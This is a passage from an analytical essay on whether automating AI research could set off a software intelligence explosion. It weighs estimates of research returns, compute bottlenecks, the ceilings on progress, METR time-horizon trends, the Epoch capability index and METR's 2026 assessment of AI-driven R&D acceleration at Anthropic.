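The last figure is the roughest. Eth and Davidson got it by dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer-science degrees. Kurzweil's example of a 43,000-fold gain comes from linear programming, whose r is barely above 1. Rapid progress in a field therefore doesn't guarantee high returns to research, because research effort may have grown almost as fast.

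Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement. Improvements made after a model's main training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and so might new abilities that efficiency figures miss. This gave them a range of about 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware grew throughout the historical record but is fixed in their scenario. The crucial question is whether r is above 1, and their final range is centred on 1 in proportional terms, so it can't determine on its own whether a software explosion would happen. They still considered one at least "decently likely".

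Newer estimates are somewhat higher but not much more certain. Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one lay entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues used the average of these estimates to calculate how research would speed up after full automation. They assumed that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does today, and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

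The calculation sets λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, at 1.40, although Jones's growth model caps it at 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6, which is hard to believe for millions of similar AI systems. With r unchanged, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. So the choice of λ shifts the date by a few years at most, while an r below 1 would prevent the acceleration altogether.

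The true r could be higher or lower than the historical estimates. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some improvements only help much at large scale. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small ones with little. Some of the progress attributed to research may therefore have depended on more chips, which would make the estimates too high for a period of fixed hardware. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make them too low. Counting paper authors is also a crude way to measure effort, and Chan and colleagues say it could bias the result in either direction.

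### Can researchers replace chips?

AI systems that can do research would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 to do a human researcher's daily work. If expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems, those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

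But researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and how much a shortage would matter depends on how easily labour can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight,

output = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and both start at 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(K·L). The table shows the factor by which research output rises when labour grows and K stays fixed.

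| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If σ is below 1, the lack of experiments eventually caps the speed-up, however many researchers there are. At 0.8, research could still go up to 16 times as fast, but at 0.5, even unlimited researchers would only double the pace.

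Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that wants the most research for its money buys more computing per employee, and they estimated σ from the size of that shift. Their two statistical models gave opposite results. In the first, which used total research computing, labour and computing could easily replace each other. The second accounted for the growing size of leading AI models by using the number of experiments a company could run near that size. In this version labour and computing were complements, so extra researchers would achieve little without more chips.

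The second model implies that a software explosion is impossible. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they make experiments and leading models more efficient in the same proportion. With data from only four companies, it is hard to tell which model is right.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work at a large scale. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. This is some evidence that they can, but predicting how a known design will perform is easier than finding the best of many new designs. Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to get more out of each experiment, for instance by catching bugs before it starts or stopping it as soon as the result is clear. This would probably save a lot of computing power at first, but nobody knows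 how long such savings could continue.

### Training time and data

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new training run, adding researchers would not shorten the wait.

Eth and Davidson argue that this would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. Suppose training takes two months and researchers then make it 30 times as efficient. The developer could use part of the gain to train three times as fast and the rest to train a model that is effectively ten times as large. After three such rounds, training would take a little over two days. But efficiency would have improved 27,000-fold, and the developer would have given up some growth in the models to save time.

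Developers can also improve a trained model by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how far this can go. If such methods run out and training time has a minimum, the generation time can't fall below that minimum.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback together with rising research difficulty. Its central quantity compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this quantity is below 1, the effects of an improvement weaken from one development cycle to the next. When it is above 1, they grow until the length of the cycle limits them, and rising difficulty can later end the growth. In the model, companies that share improvements can become self-amplifying together even if none of them could do so alone. Estimates for a single company might therefore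 miss self-amplifying growth across the industry.

Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers gets around this shortage in mathematics and programming. Much of AI research also offers quick feedback, but biology often requires slow and expensive experiments. Progress could therefore accelerate more in AI research than in other fields.

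### Forecasts of compressed progress

Davidson and Houlden (2025) account for uncertainties of this kind in their forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their result depends mainly on how much full automation speeds up research at the start, the returns to further research, and how far software is from its limits. Assuming that AI can already do all of the research, they put a 60% probability on the explosion packing more than three years of AI progress, at the current rate, into a single year. The calculation by Chan and colleagues gives a slightly slower pace, with nearly three and a half years of software progress in 17 months.

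The forecasts also depend on the feedback loop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives software about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. By these estimates, software is the fastest loop but the least likely to keep accelerating. Even if sceptics are right about software, progress could still accelerate later, as AI systems begin to build more factories and design better chips.

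Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several feedback loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Discoveries in one research sector help the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the combined effect of these loops outweighs diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

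This result is remarkable mainly because 5% is so little. But the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, which may be the hardest part to achieve. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change the outcome if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues caution that no data show which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. The answer could therefore be very different for software than for cancer treatment.

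### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus, who compiled the long series on computing costs, looked for signs of an approaching singularity in ordinary economic statistics. His model also depends on substitution, here between information and the economy's conventional inputs. If computers can replace labour easily enough, cheaper computing lets capital accumulate faster and take a growing share of income, and economic growth accelerates. Otherwise, the economy remains limited by whatever computers don't improve.

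Nordhaus tested several predictions of the first case, including that productivity growth would accelerate, that capital would grow faster relative to output, and that capital's share of income would rise. Most of the tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth had not accelerated. Capital's share of income had risen, as had information technology's share of total capital, but so slowly that extrapolation put the singularity about a century away.

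The tests are good evidence that cheaper computing isn't enough by itself, since computing improved enormously over the period he studied. They can't show what will happen when AI systems do research, because his data predate such systems. An explosion might also begin inside a few AI companies, long before it had much effect on national statistics.

### How far away are the ceilings?

Even if r is well above 1 today, it must eventually fall below 1, because a fixed amount of hardware can't become more capable forever. Ord lists several possible limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge and could not predict every chaotic system. Well before that point, progress could reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. It might also stall earlier because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. An explosion could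 therefore end far below the highest possible intelligence.

Computer chips are still far from the physical limits on energy efficiency. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3×10^−21 joules, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. An Nvidia H100 uses about 3.5×10^−13 joules for each 8-bit operation at peak speed. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, chips could in principle become about 100,000 times more energy-efficient. Silicon may reach its limit long before chips become that efficient, and replacing it could take decades.

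Eth and Davidson expect the first AI system that can automate AI research to need orders of magnitude more computing power for its training than a person's brain uses while they grow up, which suggests that software could learn much more efficiently. Human infants don't start from nothing, though, because evolution has already shaped their brains. It's also hard to see why AI ability should stop just above the human level, since humans were only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science.

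Modis, who sees Kurzweil's exponentials as the early parts of S-curves, expects a much lower ceiling. He argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that if Kurzweil's "knee" is the point where the S-curve starts to fall below an exponential, the remaining growth is only about ten times the growth so far. The arithmetic is reasonable for an S-curve, but the knee in Kurzweil's chart depended on where its axis ended, so it can't mark that point. Computing per dollar also rose 37-fold between Nvidia's 2016 and 2025 chips, a period that began several years after Modis wrote.

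A distant ceiling barely slows growth at first. On a standard S-curve with a ceiling a million times above the starting level, the growth rate has dropped by only 0.1% after a thousandfold increase. We therefore can't tell from past growth how much more is possible.

The height of the ceiling also determines how much research can accelerate. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times as fast once software is about 370 times as efficient as it was at the start. If the ceiling were only ten times above the starting level, progress would become less than 2.5 times as fast before it stopped. If the ceiling were a million times above it, progress could become more than 200 times as fast under the same equation. Software efficiency would then double every 15 hours, but training runs would hold progress back long before it reached that pace unless they had become much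 shorter.

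## What do measurements of AI progress show by late 2026?

If AI systems have begun to speed up their own development, measures of AI progress should eventually depart from their old trend. Two public data series go back far enough to check for this. METR, a research nonprofit, estimates the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single rating. In November 2026, METR also published a study of internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. That study provides more direct evidence about what causes the progress.

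### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's current version uses 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, such as writing a function or training a small model to sort items into categories. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR pays engineers to attempt the tasks, typically with about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate instead.

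Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times on its own, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. If t is the human time for a task and P is the system's chance of success, METR's original method fits

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β·log2(t)

Here α reflects the system's ability and β sets how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. At P = ½ the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is

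h = 2^(α/β)

The same fit gives horizons for other success rates. If β is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a system that completes five-hour tasks half the time completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time. The calculation doesn't include how long the AI takes, so a 12-hour horizon means that the system can do half of the tasks that take people 12 hours, not that it can work for 12 hours.

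To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

The table draws on Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), METR's January 2026 table, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

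| AI system | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon's doubling time depends on the start date. In January 2026 METR (2026) put it at 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The horizon grows 3.6-fold a year at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest. The series from 2019 also combines two sets of tasks, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on its newer, larger set. Later estimates lie between the extremes. The UK AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in May 2026,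 and Anthropic gave roughly four months in June.

The newest data points matter most to any argument about acceleration, and they are the least certain. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Even if the value for GPT-5 were exact, an interval that wide would allow a doubling time between the two releases anywhere from six weeks to a year.

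METR has too few hard tasks. To bracket a system's ability, it needs some tasks that the system can do and some that the system can't, and Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest ones. The long tasks also have weaker human data, since METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, so the entry for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's plot ends with that entry, in May 2026.

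In March METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less (METR, 2026). At a doubling time of four months, a 20% reduction moves a model back along the trend by less than six weeks. More worryingly, METR observed that other choices of analysis matter more and more as AI systems approach the top of the task set.

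Nguyen and Fithian point to a different weakness, near the bottom of the scale. They reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A system could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold gain, takes a much larger one. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if they are right, the doublings since o1 represent more progress than most of the doublings between GPT-4 and o1, and there has been some acceleration that the straight line doesn't show.

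### A rating built from many benchmarks

For its Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimates each system's ability from its scores on many benchmarks, not just one set of software tasks. It uses the same family of statistical methods that examiners use to compare candidates who took different exams. Because the index combines so much data, its points have no meaning outside it.

The highest score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI finds that the highest score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later estimate, using data to September 2026, puts growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, so growth has been roughly steady since it sped up in 2024.

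A straight line on the index and an exponential in time horizons are compatible, because the shape of a curve depends on the scale. The break in 2024 is more informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data held back from the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, a preview of o1, in September 2024.

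### Three curves through the same points

METR's original exponential fitted the logarithms of the horizons with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. METR found that a straight line and a hyperbola both fitted substantially worse. But a good fit over six years doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue, and forecasters have projected both faster and slower growth than the exponential predicts.

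The steeper curve comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the super-exponential version of their forecast, each doubling of the time horizon takes about 10% less time than the one before. They reason that a system able to do month-long projects may need few new skills to do two-month projects. If the first doubling takes four months, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months.

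Over a short period, this super-exponential curve is hard to tell from an exponential with the same starting pace. After one year, the exponential has grown 8-fold and the super-exponential about 10-fold, a difference well within METR's uncertainty for Opus 4.6. After two years, the factors are 64 and about 415. Critics objected that the shrinking doubling times came more from the forecasters' assumptions than from the data. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but a constant doubling time is also an assumption.

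Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that progress will follow a flatter curve. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and found that growth passed its midpoint on 6 June 2025. The mean squared difference between actual and fitted horizons was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

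That comparison favours the S-curve because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for every system. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, so a 15-minute error counts the same whether the horizon is 4 minutes or 150, and the last few systems largely determine the score. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that they tested the curves on the same data used to fit them, and that their models have more parameters than METR's.

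Later systems have ruled out the simple S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its midpoint height. At the June 2025 midpoint, the longest horizon was between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour and the three and a half hours that GPT-5 reached in August, so the ceiling could be at most about seven hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, and its lower bound for Mythos Preview is 16.

Ge and colleagues offer a second model with a better rationale, which treats a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They prove that when several S-curves start one after another and are multiplied together, the result looks roughly exponential until the last one passes its midpoint, and then flattens. In their fit, the base-model curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to reach its midpoint in June 2026. Progress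 would then stall unless developers found another breakthrough of similar size.

This model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about July 2026, two months after METR's plot ends, so METR's horizons can't yet distinguish between them. The Epoch index shows no plateau so far, since GPT-6 Astra's score in September was on trend or slightly above it. Ge and colleagues themselves call continued exponential growth plausible and present the plateau as an alternative. The conference version of their paper, *Position*, has a less cautious title, which states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

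In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander grants that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve but finds it annoying when people say so in reply to a forecast. His irritation is understandable because that reply, unlike the second model by Ge and colleagues, gives no date for the bend.

None of these fits could show whether growth leads to a singularity, which on Ord's analysis no finite stretch of data can settle.

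### Faster growth without a feedback loop

A steeper curve also doesn't show that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. The clearest example is the break in 2024, which coincided with a new training method that human researchers developed. AI systems at the time had a time horizon of minutes and could contribute little research.

More spending can have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, the training stage behind reasoning models, initially used a small part of developers' computing power, so they could multiply that part many times without multiplying their total budgets. This growth has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total.

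The same doubt applied to Claude Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reviewed the evidence in spring 2026 and thought that an acceleration driven by Anthropic might be starting. But Mythos was a single data point, and he noted that an unusually large increase in training compute could explain it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing what happens inside the companies.

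### How much of the research does AI do?

Most of the figures on this come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also says that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

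Researchers have to choose questions, design experiments and interpret results as well as write code, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. If research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power s, with everything else unchanged, the extra code would make research 2.8 times as productive at s = ½ and twice as productive at s = ⅓. Thomas Kwa of METR worked through the standard economic models more carefully and concluded that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful because AI systems can produce long-winded code at almost no cost. Some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

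In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic estimates that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models. The share doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up the work, and AI presumably takes over the easier tasks first.

OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. This claim is also based on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

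The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more direct test by METR. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. In 82 recorded steps, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of work, for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

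METR used these results to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. The estimates ranged from zero to $3,300, so the best systems at the time were competitive only for small improvements. However, the volunteers had already found most of the easy gains, and the newest models tested are well behind those that Anthropic was using internally by the autumn.

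In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, gives a reason to expect such uneven results. He compares the parts of AI development by how easily ideas can be tested. Agents should do well at writing better prompts and software around a finished model, because each trial is quick. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, is harder for them because it is hard to tell whether a change will work at full scale. He calls AI research self-sustaining if each generation of AI, with no human input, produces a larger improvement in the next than the one before it did.

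Cunningham and eight other economists developed the idea in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They break the loop into links and multiply the links' strengths to see whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine say the least certain link is how much an increase in AI capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They call their numerical estimates "very loose" and a first draft. They write that shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could end an acceleration, but they don't find the evidence for either overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

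### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). Between August and the end of October, METR examined Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

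The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the previous estimate, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7. He adds that with public models alone, one could still argue that scores jumped once at Mythos and the pace otherwise didn't change.

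The estimate also depends on analytical choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. In the first case, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration is measurement error. The figure of 1.4 fits the Epoch index better, where the frontier has risen only slightly faster than its trend since GPT-5.

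METR's best guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

That guess implies that AI has less than doubled the pace. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI causes 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. With the factor of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives 1.3. For comparison, the growth rate in Kurzweil's formula for computing power takes about 57 years to double, though the formula concerns hardware and METR's estimate concerns benchmark scores.

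AI taking over research doesn't easily explain why the curve steepened around October 2025, because by Anthropic's own measure Claude still led less than 1% of the research in February 2026. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It also found that AI now speeds up research mainly by assisting people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports its judgement that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

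Anthropic's employees described much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had claimed about half that gain. These figures come from informal polls, and people are poor judges of how long their work would otherwise have taken. But if the figures are roughly right, a large increase in effective labour has coincided with at most a doubling of progress. Either something else limits the research, such as computing power for experiments, or the newest gains have yet to show up in finished models.

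METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would clearly stop further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

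Before the study, Anthropic had played down the speed-up. Its safety policy treats two years of progress in one as an early-warning threshold, and in a public report in August it said that AI was accelerating its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that the true factor might well be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not scientifically meaningful given such wide uncertainty, but it does matter for what Anthropic has promised to do.

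A doubling within a year would be a large change, but it doesn't establish that the loop will keep accelerating. A one-time rise in productivity, followed by progress at a constant, faster rate, would produce the same single bend in the index. Telling the two apart would require seeing the pace rise again as better models contribute to the research, and only about a year of data exists since the bend.

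### Benchmarks against real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the best-known charts of AI progress greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released on AI use inside their own companies. He finds that the length of real research tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. He attributes the gap to how researchers build benchmarks. A program has to be able to mark each answer right or wrong, which favours tidy tasks over the messy ones common in everyday work.

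Lee makes a similar point about ordinary workplaces, where tasks depend on other people, goals change halfway through and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, so METR could be right about Anthropic's models and Naam about office work.

Naam's evidence is also limited. At a doubling time of four months, June to October covers only one doubling, which is weak evidence for a claim about trends. He also has hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published the kind he needs, and the acceleration METR found is specific to Anthropic. Still, his figures describe research that people actually wanted done, and an acceleration that appeared only on benchmarks could not drive a feedback loop.

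### How far the forecasts differ

Forecasters who extrapolate the recent curves expect automated research soon. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months. Chan and colleagues reported in September that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on research led by Claude and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027. His extrapolation is the least reliable of the three because it relies on a few months of the company's own ratings.

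The choice between METR's fast and slow trends makes only a modest difference to such dates. If the time horizon starts at 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches about 500 working hours, the length of a three-month project, in November 2027. If it doubles every 196 days, as it has over the whole series since 2019, it reaches that length a year later. Both dates are for tasks like METR's at a 50% success rate, so the messiness that Naam describes could delay useful automation by much more than the choice of trend does.

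The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, got much later dates. It asked when AI will outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the forecasters, in both cases assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. This definition is far more demanding than the automation of AI research, which explains part of the gap. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The experts answered in April and May 2026, six months before METR's study of Anthropic. thezvi reports that many people moved towards earlier dates because of that study.
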